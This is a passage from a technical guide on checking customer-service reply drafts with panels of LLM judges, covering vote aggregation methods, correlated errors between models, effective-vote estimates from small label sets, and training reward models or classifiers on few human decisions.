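The panel that Verga and colleagues introduced consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The human annotators marked whether an answer to a factual question contained the reference answer. The panel agreed with them more closely than GPT-4 did, but it did not clearly beat its own best member. In the table, 1 would be perfect agreement:

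| Question set | GPT-4 | Best single member of the panel | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

Part of the panel's lead over GPT-4 also came from the prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions to 0.725, which closed most of the gap. The panel's ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.917 with the public's, compared with 0.883 for its best members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

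These results support a panel mainly when the firm doesn't know which judge is best. The best judge varied across question sets, and the panel always did nearly as well as that judge or better. But checking whether an answer matches a reference is easier than deciding whether a customer reply is acceptable, so the gains may not be the same size for customer replies.

Lail's 2026 study reports a much larger gain, but from a different method. Its "ensemble" is the average of eight scores that one model, GPT-5.4, gave each answer. The test was RewardBench 2, where each question has four answers and the judge must score the right one highest. Averaging eight scores raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the cost. Averaging three gave about 70% of that gain. Adding the one-sentence criterion to the eight-score method brought accuracy to 83.6%.

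Asking the same model several times reduces only its random errors. If a model has an 80% chance of being right on every draft, a majority of five attempts would be right 94.2% of the time, as in Condorcet's theorem. If it is instead always right on 80% of drafts and always wrong on the rest, the majority would still be right 80% of the time. When a model consistently gets the refund policy wrong, only a different model, a better prompt or a person can correct the error.

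Lail's results show that real models make consistent errors too. Lail compared the smaller GPT-5.4 mini with the full model, whose choice always rested on eight scores. With one score, mini chose the same answer as the full model 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 78% with five scores, but only to 79% with eight. On the remaining fifth of the questions, at least one of the models still failed to pick the right answer, even with eight scores each.

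Ties also inflated the gain. Lail counted a tie for the highest score as an error, and ties made up 353 of the single attempt's roughly 490 errors. With eight scores, there were 77 ties among about 320 errors. Other errors increased from about 140 to 240, so the whole net gain came from breaking ties. Breaking them at random would probably have achieved some of that gain without the extra scores. A single approve-or-reject verdict can't tie in this way, so the firm shouldn't expect a ten-point gain from asking the same model again.

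Repeated scoring can still make a cheap model competitive. With eight scores and the criterion, GPT-5.4 mini reached 81.5%. The full model reached the same figure with eight scores and no criterion, but cost about four times as much.

### Weighting the judges without human labels

Ai and colleagues prove that equal votes are the best way to combine independent judges that are equally accurate. Equal votes can be a poor choice when accuracy varies. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the best judge alone would do better.

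Human labels can show which judge deserves more weight, but the pattern of votes also contains some of that information. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to use it for patient records, where several observers might record the same fact differently and nobody knew the truth. For the firm, their method would work as follows:

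1. Take the majority verdict on each draft as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each judge's votes with the provisional answers to estimate its catch rate and false rejection rate. The share of provisional rejections gives the base rate.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each draft is bad.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose three judges vote on 1,000 unlabelled drafts and the majority rejects 100. The first comparison might look like this:

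| Judge | Rejections among the 100 drafts the majority rejected | Rejections among the other 900 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 9 |
| B | 70 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 90 |

Judge A looks the most reliable. If a judge has catch rate *c* and false rejection rate *f*, changing its vote from "approve" to "reject" multiplies the odds that a draft is bad by:

*c*(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *c*)*f*)

That is 891 for A, about 44 for B and 13.5 for C. A's vote counts for more than B's and C's together, since 44 × 13.5 is about 600. After one round, without any human labels, a draft that only A rejects has a 58% chance of being bad and a draft that only A approves has a 49% chance, so the method overturns the majority in both cases.

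Like Condorcet's theorem, the method assumes that the judges' errors are independent. It also needs enough data to estimate each judge's error rates. There are two per judge for approve-or-reject votes and 20 per judge for a five-point scale.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) reduces those 20 numbers to five by using the fact that a 4 is better than a 3. The method assumes that each output has a hidden quality. Four numbers describe how lenient a judge is, and the fifth describes how sharply its ratings rise with quality. A judge that rates at random gets almost no weight. If the judges rate several qualities, such as coherence and relevance, AGORA also estimates how these tend to go together, so ratings of one help predict another.

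Ahn tested AGORA on 100 panels of five models, drawn at random from a pool of ten, and measured how closely each panel's ranking of outputs matched people's. On samples of 50 news summaries, the mean rank correlation was 0.545 for AGORA, 0.518 for a plain average and 0.514 for Dawid and Skene's method. AGORA also did best on chat replies and translations, on both small samples and full datasets, but it never beat the plain average by more than 0.03.

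Choosing which models to use can matter as much as using AGORA. On the small samples of summaries, leaving out the judge that agreed least with the others and averaging the rest scored 0.538, achieving most of AGORA's gain. On the full set of summaries, a single model, gemma-4-31B, scored 0.566, about the same as the average AGORA panel at 0.568. AGORA also offers little to a firm that collects only approve-or-reject votes. Ahn proves that if outputs are either good or bad and there are only two possible ratings, AGORA needs as many items as Dawid and Skene's method to reach the same accuracy.

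Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do not assume that the judges are independent. They use the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets whose parts influence one another. Their method estimates a weight for each judge and a number for each pair of judges that reflects how often the two vote alike for reasons other than the truth. In the fullest version, the pair numbers can differ between good and bad outputs.

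In an invented example, judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike and judge 2 usually votes differently. On one question, judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. A calculation that assumes the judges are independent gives "yes" a probability of 97%, even when it uses each judge's true error rates. A calculation that accounts for the dependence gives only 4%, because this combination of votes is much rarer when the right answer is yes than when it is no.

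They then tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three yes-or-no tasks. The methods learned from 1,000 to 3,000 items without human labels.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted votes, assuming independence | Fullest Ising version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

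These gains are much larger than those from weighting alone, but the firm would need more than three judges to use the Ising method. Three approve-or-reject votes can form only eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns provide seven independent numbers. Dawid and Skene's method uses all seven to estimate two error rates per judge and the base rate, which leaves none for the links between judges that the Ising method also has to estimate.

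None of these methods can detect a mistake that every judge makes. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias the judges share, and the same is true of any method that relies only on votes. Suppose 1,000 of the firm's 5,000 bad drafts promise items that are out of stock, and no judge has access to the stock list. All three judges approve every one of these drafts, so the votes look like votes on good drafts. If the judges perform as before on the other 4,000, an estimate based on the votes alone would be that the majority catches 84% of bad drafts, when it catches 67.5%. Human labels would reveal the problem, because in a 200-label test set, about four of the 20 drafts that humans rejected would be out-of-stock promises that all three judges had approved.

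## Why models' shared mistakes weaken the vote

The case for voting depends on judges making their mistakes independently, but language models often make the same ones. If all three of the firm's judges approve a false promise because it sounds reasonable, their three approvals provide no more information than one.

### Error correlation and effective votes

*Error correlation* is the degree to which judges are wrong on the same items. It is 0 if two judges' mistakes are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 drafts. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 4, since 20% of 20% is 4%. If they are both wrong on 10, their error correlation is:

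(0.10 − 0.04) / (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.375

The numerator is the overlap beyond what chance would produce. The denominator is the largest possible excess, the value it would reach if both judges were wrong on the same 20 drafts.

A panel's *effective votes* are the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel. The usual formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, who worked on surveys:

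effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the mean error correlation across all pairs of judges. The formula works because averaging reduces random variation. If *k* judges are similarly accurate and their errors are independent, the variance of their average error is 1/*k* of a single judge's. If their errors are positively correlated, that fraction rises to (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

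*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.391 among nine well-known models on one task. At that level, three judges provide 1.7 effective votes, five provide 1.95 and nine provide 2.2. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation would never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Effective votes don't directly give the accuracy of a majority, but a simple model shows the size of the loss. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time. On 39.1% of items, all the judges give one shared verdict, which is also right 80% of the time. On the other 60.9%, they vote independently. Any two judges then have an error correlation of exactly 0.391, and a majority of nine is right this often:

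0.391 × 80% + 0.609 × 98% = 91%

| Judges | Effective votes | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, shared verdicts on 39.1% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 90% | 86% |
| 5 | 1.95 | 94% | 89% |
| 9 | 2.2 | 98% | 91% |

If three judges shared verdicts to the same degree and each caught 75% of bad drafts, their majority vote would miss about 965 of the firm's 5,000 bad drafts a month, compared with 781 if they were independent. It would also hold about 1,080 good drafts instead of 326. Missed bad drafts would increase most under the rule that any one judge can hold a draft, from 78 to about 536, because that rule depends on at least one judge noticing what the others missed.

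### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli tested them on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the likelier of two explanations for what happened. Each item from these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as the right answer. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers.

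| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the three inference datasets, the majority vote scored 8 to 22 percentage points below the prediction for independent judges. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, or two items in 1,000.

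Judges may make the same mistakes partly because some items are hard for everyone, but on MNLI, differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. To estimate this, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, measured each judge's errors within each group, and simulated judges who made those errors independently. With ten groups, the figure rose to 13.5%. Some items may still be hard for models for reasons that don't affect people, and this method would count errors on those items as shared mistakes. The distinction matters little to a firm, because the panel is wrong either way.

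Many of these items also have no clear answer. On MNLI, at least 80% of people agreed on the label for only 179 of the 1,000 items. The right answer is probably clearer for the firm's drafts, so its judges may do better. But even on the 179 items where people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 effective votes.

Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, but they were still sometimes wrong. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). When they disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would be unanimous and wrong only about 0.02% of the time. A firm that sends every unanimously approved draft without review can therefore expect to send some bad ones.

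Kohli tried several ways to make the judges less alike. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness to the answers left the count on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the count to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

Weighting the votes helped little. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weights based on the judges' measured accuracy raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Weights based on correlations between the judges' errors raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

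Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation between models' mistakes. This conclusion is broader than the tests support, because they did not include the Ising method that gave Balasubramanian and colleagues larger gains on other tasks.

### Why the count depends on what it measures

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 mostly newer models from ten companies, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on the same three inference datasets. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges were again worth about two effective votes.

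The researchers point out that this measure discards information. Suppose 60% of people say that one sentence follows from another, 10% say the two contradict each other and 30% say neither. Kohli's measure counts a judge's choice of either less popular answer as the same mistake. Li and colleagues therefore tried two other measures.

One measure shows how closely the judges' votes match the spread of human opinion. If people split 60–30–10, the ideal panel would split the same way. The result is the number of randomly chosen people whose votes would typically come as close to that spread as the panel's. The other measure shows how varied the judges' departures from human opinion are, expressed as the number of randomly chosen people whose departures would be as varied.

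| What the count measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether judges are wrong on the same items | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| How closely their votes match the spread of human opinion | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.45 |
| How varied their departures from human opinion are | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The third count is the highest because variety alone doesn't make the panel accurate. Judges can differ from human opinion in different ways and still have an average far from it. Li and colleagues prove this with an example in which one panel has more varied errors than another but a worse average, even though its individual members are just as accurate.

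The firm wants a single decision to send or hold each draft, so the first measure suits it better. A company that wanted to know what share of its customers would find a reply rude would care more about the second. Neither measure supports using a very large panel. On the second measure, Li and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited similar judges would raise the counts only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

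### Which models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made its largest comparisons on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. Each question in the 71-model set had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time if they picked at random. They did so 60% of the time. In the 349-model set, which had more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

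Three features predicted which models would share wrong answers:

- **The same company or architecture.** In the larger set, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture 7.6 points more often.
- **Similar size.** Models with similar numbers of parameters also shared more errors.
- **High accuracy.** In the smaller set, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with other models about 5.5 points more often when both were wrong. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

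The last finding makes it harder to choose a panel, because the best judges also tend to be the most alike. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Kohli also found that judges from different families tend to make the same mistakes. Their error correlations averaged 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for pairs from the same family. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Choosing panel judges from three companies is still sensible, but it reduces shared errors only slightly.

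Adding a different type of model to the vote may not remove shared mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a typed decision model, which returns probabilities over options that the caller defines and writes no explanation. They compared it with inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on tasks such as grading essays and rating chatbot replies. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets. The three language models, judging separately, gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected figure would have been about 50%. More expensive models from the same three companies gave Jev's wrong answer 95% of the time.

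Some of those errors may be matters of opinion. In the datasets where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. The written instructions may also have been incomplete. On one set of essays, 36% of the grades people gave were in the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4% for Jev or any of the three language models. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. If that is right, a firm can fix some shared mistakes by improving its written policy, which every judge reads.

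Low correlation is also only half of what a firm needs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers both accept something false. If each checker misses a share *m* of bad drafts and their errors have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

Suppose two of the firm's judges each miss 25% of bad drafts, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. They would both miss 650 of the month's 5,000 bad drafts. Replacing one with an equally accurate judge from another company might lower the correlation to 0.26, and they would then both miss about 556. If the firm kept the original pair and improved its policy so that each missed 20%, with the correlation unchanged, they would both miss 488, so the modest gain in accuracy would reduce shared misses more than the sizeable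 drop in correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations like these with simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written verdicts. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The results may differ for written verdicts, but the formula applies to them too.

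To find panels that were both accurate and varied, Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models on each of four datasets and considered every way of replacing one or two of them. In all eight cases, they found a replacement that raised the variety of the models' errors by 25% to 56% and the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and those they added ranked between fifteenth and last. On SNLI, for example, they replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-max, ranked first and fourth, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, ranked thirtieth and thirty-second.

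The new panels are much more varied, but the evidence that they are more accurate is weak. They got between 1 and 11 more items right per 1,000, and Li and colleagues tested them on the same items used to choose them. With thousands of possible replacements, some would look slightly better by luck. A firm with 200 test labels has even less basis for searching for a better panel this way. Still, a weaker judge can be worth including if it detects errors the others miss.

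### Comparing a panel with its best member

Several other studies found that a majority vote did no better than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. The models were answering exam questions rather than judging outputs. The weakest scored below 60%, so a more selective panel would probably have done better.

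*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well small models judge whether a solution is correct when given the right answer. A more selective panel gained almost nothing. Of all the possible three-judge panels drawn from the five best models, the best reached 89.61% accuracy and the worst 88.82%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Letting judges debate lowered accuracy even in the best debate test, by 0.77 points compared with the same model judging alone. Rao and Callison-Burch also pooled their judges' verdicts, and the result was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

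But the best member is a demanding standard, because a firm needs human labels to know which judge that is. The comparison looks different against an average judge:

| Study and task | Judges | Average judge | Best judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Li and colleagues, MNLI | 32 | 66.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% |
| Li and colleagues, SNLI | 32 | 81.2% | 85.3% | 86.5% |
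| Li and colleagues, AlphaNLI | 32 | 90.6% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 15 | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The majority beat the average judge every time, by between 2 and 10 points.

Verga and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about panels partly because they mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, which was not a member of it.

Picking the best judge by reputation is risky because the ranking changes with the task. Of the models Li and colleagues tested, Grok 4.6 agreed with people least on MNLI and most on AlphaNLI. The firm's 200 test labels may not identify the best judge either, since they can show only large differences between judges.

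Labels can also improve the panel. On all three inference datasets, a majority vote of Li and colleagues' five most accurate models beat the best single model by 0.3 to 1.6 points, while a majority vote of all 32 beat it only on SNLI. A firm without labels should therefore use a panel mainly as protection against choosing a poor judge. Once it has labels, it should drop the weak judges that add nothing and check whether the remaining panel beats its best member by enough to justify the extra calls.

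### Estimating effective votes from 100 to 200 labels

A firm can find some shared mistakes before it has any labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this must share a mistake. After the researchers corrected for models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. The firm could ask each judge, in separate prompts, whether a draft follows the refund rule and whether the draft breaks the rule. The check misses judges whose two answers are consistent but wrong, so it gives only a minimum count of shared mistakes.

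To estimate effective votes, the firm needs a random sample of drafts with human labels:

1. Run every judge on the labelled drafts and mark each verdict that differs from the staff decision.
2. Ask a second person to reread any draft on which all the judges differ from staff. A mistaken label makes every accurate judge look wrong at once, which inflates the correlation.
3. For each pair of judges, count the errors each one made and the errors they have in common, and calculate their correlation.
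4. Average the correlations and put the result into Kish's formula.
5. Draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled drafts, allowing repeats, and recalculate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error.

For step 3, if two judges make *a* and *b* errors on *n* drafts and have *s* of them in common, their correlation is:

(*n* × *s* − *a* × *b*) / √(*a*(*n* − *a*) × *b*(*n* − *b*))

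Suppose the firm tests three judges on its 200 test labels. Each judge approves 5 of the 20 bad drafts and holds 9 of the 180 good ones, for a total of 14 errors. If their errors were independent, each pair of judges would share about one. The three pairs share 6, 5 and 7 errors, which give correlations of 0.39, 0.31 and 0.46. With a mean correlation of 0.39, the three judges provide about 1.7 effective votes.

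The margin of error on the number of effective votes depends on how many mistakes there are to compare. For Kohli's nine judges on 1,000 MNLI items, the 95% interval ran from 2.07 to 2.31, a margin of about 0.12. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so it would be about 0.27 with 200 items and 0.38 with 100. But the firm has far fewer errors to compare, because its judges are wrong on 7% of items, while Kohli's were wrong on about a third. If all three of the firm's judges are wrong together on four drafts, the approximate interval runs from 1.4 to 2.2 effective votes. With 100 labels and the same proportions, it would run from 1.3 to 2.4. Such an interval is narrow enough to show that the firm doesn't have three independent judges, but too wide for choosing between two similar panels.

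Kohli recommends caution when effective votes are less than half the number of judges. This rule can flag a large panel even when it carries more information than a small one. On MNLI, an average three-judge panel passed with 1.69 effective votes, while the full panel of nine failed with 2.18. It makes more sense to measure how much each extra judge adds. Going from three judges to five added about 0.27 effective votes on average, and going from five to nine added another 0.22.

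The firm should also count the bad drafts that every judge approved, since no voting rule can catch those. Suppose staff rejected all four drafts on which all three judges were wrong, and a second reader agrees with staff. The judges then unanimously approved 4 of the 20 bad drafts, or 20%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 42%. That interval corresponds to between about 400 and 2,100 drafts a month. If the judges' mistakes were independent, all three would approve only 78 bad drafts a month. Reading the four drafts may show what went wrong. If they all promise items that are out of stock, giving the judges the stock list will help more than adding a fourth judge.

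## Training a reward model or classifier on few decisions

A panel can miss a bad draft because the written policy leaves out the rule the draft breaks. A trained checker can sometimes learn such a rule from past decisions, if those decisions include enough examples of it. If the example firm splits its 400 labels evenly, it has 200 to train on, including 20 rejections.

### The two training losses

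During training, the model gives each output a score. A *loss* measures how badly the scores fit the human labels, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. Both standard losses turn scores into probabilities with the logistic function:

σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is 0.5 when *x* is 0 and approaches 1 as *x* grows.

When the labels are comparisons, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It says that the probability of people preferring one reply to another depends on the difference between their scores:

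loss = −log σ(score of the preferred reply − score of the other reply)

Suppose a supervisor prefers reply A to reply B, and the model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31. The correction to the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong preference, so it would be 2.7 times as large in the second case.

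When the labels are approvals and rejections, the logistic loss applies the same function to one draft's score. If *p* = σ(score) is the predicted probability that staff would reject the draft, then:

loss = −log *p* if staff rejected it, or −log(1 − *p*) if they approved it

A draft with a score of −1 has a predicted 27% chance of rejection. The loss is 1.31 if staff rejected it and 0.31 if they approved it.

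The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. A reward model trained on comparisons can therefore rank two replies correctly without showing whether either is fit to send. The firm would still need some approve-or-reject labels to decide what score is high enough for a reply to be sent.

The logistic loss has a different problem when rejections are rare. If 10% of drafts are rejected, a model that gives every draft a 10% chance of rejection matches the overall rate, but with a cut-off of 50% it approves everything. The firm can lower the cut-off, or it can count each rejection nine times in training so that both classes have equal total weight. After this reweighting, a predicted 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 10%, so staff shouldn't read the model's output as a probability.

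The firm could also turn its 200 training labels into 3,600 comparisons by pairing each rejected draft with each approved one. These comparisons would still contain only 20 examples of what staff reject.

### Training options by number of labels

A firm with fewer labels should train fewer of the model's parameters. The label counts in this table are rough starting points, not the counts at which a trained model becomes more accurate than prompted judges.

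| Method | What the firm trains | Labels to start with | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on an existing reward model's score | Two numbers | About 20 of the rarer class | None |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | One weight per number in the embedding | 50 to a few hundred | None |
| Contrastive few-shot training (SetFit) | A small embedding model, then a logistic regression | About 10 to 50 per class | Moderate, larger with very few labels |
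| Low-rank fine-tuning of a small language model | A small share of the model's parameters | Several hundred to several thousand | Often large below a thousand |

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that an existing model produces to represent a text's meaning. Logistic regression learns a weight for each number and adds up the weighted numbers to get a score. With a thousand weights and only 200 drafts, it could fit the training labels perfectly by coincidence, so the firm should add a penalty for large weights. Training takes seconds on a laptop. The penalized loss has a single minimum, so every run on the same labels gives the same classifier. A different set of 200 drafts would give a different one.

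This simple approach can perform comparably to much heavier training. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, trained reward models on 1,000 comparisons in three ways, starting from the same eight-billion-parameter language model. They tested each one by having the language model write 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model choose one. A separate, stronger reward model then scored the chosen answers, so the results don't directly measure what people would prefer.

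| What the training changed | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A small network reading fixed embeddings | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| A low-rank addition to the language model | 1.28 | 0.57 |
| Every parameter of the language model | 1.49 | 0.69 |

Before fitting the logistic regression, SetFit trains a small embedding model on pairs of labelled drafts, moving the embeddings of drafts from the same class closer together and those from different classes further apart. The firm's 20 rejections give 190 pairs of rejected drafts and 3,600 mixed pairs. The method works best when the drafts in a class have something in common. A rude reply and a polite promise of a forbidden refund are both rejections, but pulling their embeddings together may teach the model little. The method is better suited to checking a single rule, such as whether a draft promises a delivery date. Results differ from run to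 run because they depend on which pairs the software draws and in what order.

Low-rank fine-tuning changes the language model itself but keeps the change small. A typical layer contains a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. The method adds to this grid the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and trains only their 65,536 numbers. That is 0.4% of the original number, but still far more than 200 labels can determine. The training needs a graphics processor and a model whose weights the firm can download.

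Low-rank training also starts from random numbers and uses the examples in random order, so with few labels, two runs on the same data can produce noticeably different checkers. The firm should train about five times with different random seeds and compare the results. If one run catches 12 of the 20 bad test drafts and another catches 15, the seed alone has moved the catch rate from 60% to 75%. Averaging the five models' scores usually gives a steadier checker than picking the run that did best on the test set. Picking the best run would also make the measured catch rate too high.

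The remaining option is to start from a reward model that someone else has trained. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released eight in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million comparisons. People carefully checked a small part of the data, using search engines to check facts and running code to test it. Language models labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had labelled. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, looked for pairs it got wrong, collected more like them and repeated this eight times. They then used the reward model and language models to filter and label tens of millions more pairs without human help.

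The smallest model averaged 70.9% on seven benchmarks, about the same as GPT-4o prompted as a judge (70.4%). The eight-billion-parameter version based on Qwen3 averaged 79.3%, compared with 73.8% for an earlier open reward model with 70 billion parameters.

The simplest way to adapt such a model is to leave it unchanged and fit a logistic regression with its score as the only input. This fits only a slope and an intercept, so 20 rejections can be enough. However, the score reflects general preferences, and the Qwen3 version predicted real people's choices only 70.6% of the time on one of the seven benchmarks. The model also has no information about the firm's refund window, so a warm, fluent reply that promises a refund after 45 days could get an excellent score. With several hundred comparisons of its own, the firm could train the model further with the low-rank method. With fewer, it could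 add judges' answers about specific rules as inputs to the logistic regression.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Some labels teach a model more than others. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared ways of choosing pairs in a simulation. They gave 100 items hidden quality values, simulated people's comparisons, and measured how closely each method recovered the values. Their best method works in rounds, like a chess tournament, and favours pairs with the highest value of:

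P(A beats B) × P(B beats A)

This is 0.25 when both items are equally likely to win and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance of winning, so the method concentrates its comparisons on closely matched items. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average in one experiment, and the paper gives a budget of about 550 in another. The Bradley–Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake it.

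The apparently large saving comes from a task that is easier than the firm's. The method ranks 100 known items, which form only 4,950 pairs, whereas a checker has to score drafts that nobody has compared. The simulation also involved no text, language model or people.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested the selection of answers for labelling with real text. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and a small group of networks estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then chose two answers for a language model to label. The networks learned from these labels before the next batch.

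Melikidze and colleagues introduced two rules that select pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other, rather than closely matched pairs. When they used the pairs to fine-tune a language model directly, 5,000 to 10,000 chosen pairs beat 60,000 random ones. Training a reward model was much less efficient, taking about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

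With all the data, a reward model trained on pairs chosen by one of the new rules scored 0.629 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.568 for random pairs. Two established selection rules scored 0.514 and 0.520, so a sophisticated rule can do worse than random selection. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise, even with this much data.

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they have different goals. Comparing closely matched items resolves the most uncertainty when ranking a fixed set. For teaching a model what good answers look like, pairs with a clear difference are more reliable, because the label on a close pair may be little better than a guess. Neither study shows what happens with a few hundred human labels. Until the firm has thousands of labeled comparisons, choosing pairs at random is a reasonable default.

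With approve-or-reject labels, the firm is mainly short of rejections, and a rough checker can help it find them efficiently. The checker in the earlier example holds 6,000 drafts a month, of which 3,750 are bad. Reading 100 held drafts would take 100 minutes and yield about 62 rejections, compared with about 10 from 100 random drafts. But those 62 would be the kinds of mistake the checker already finds, so the firm should also read some drafts the checker approves, even though only about three in 100 would be bad. It should use all these extra labels for training rather than testing.

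### Creating more training data from the same labels

Instead of collecting more labels, a firm can try to extract more training examples from each one. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, did this with a *generative* reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing the better answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model to reason in writing.
2. Ask it to judge each labelled pair several times, without telling it which answer people preferred.
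3. Compare each judgement with the human label, and grade it as confident or unsure according to how predictable the model found its own wording.
4. Pair every correct judgement with every incorrect one, and train the model to favour the correct one. A confident success paired with a confident mistake gets the most weight.

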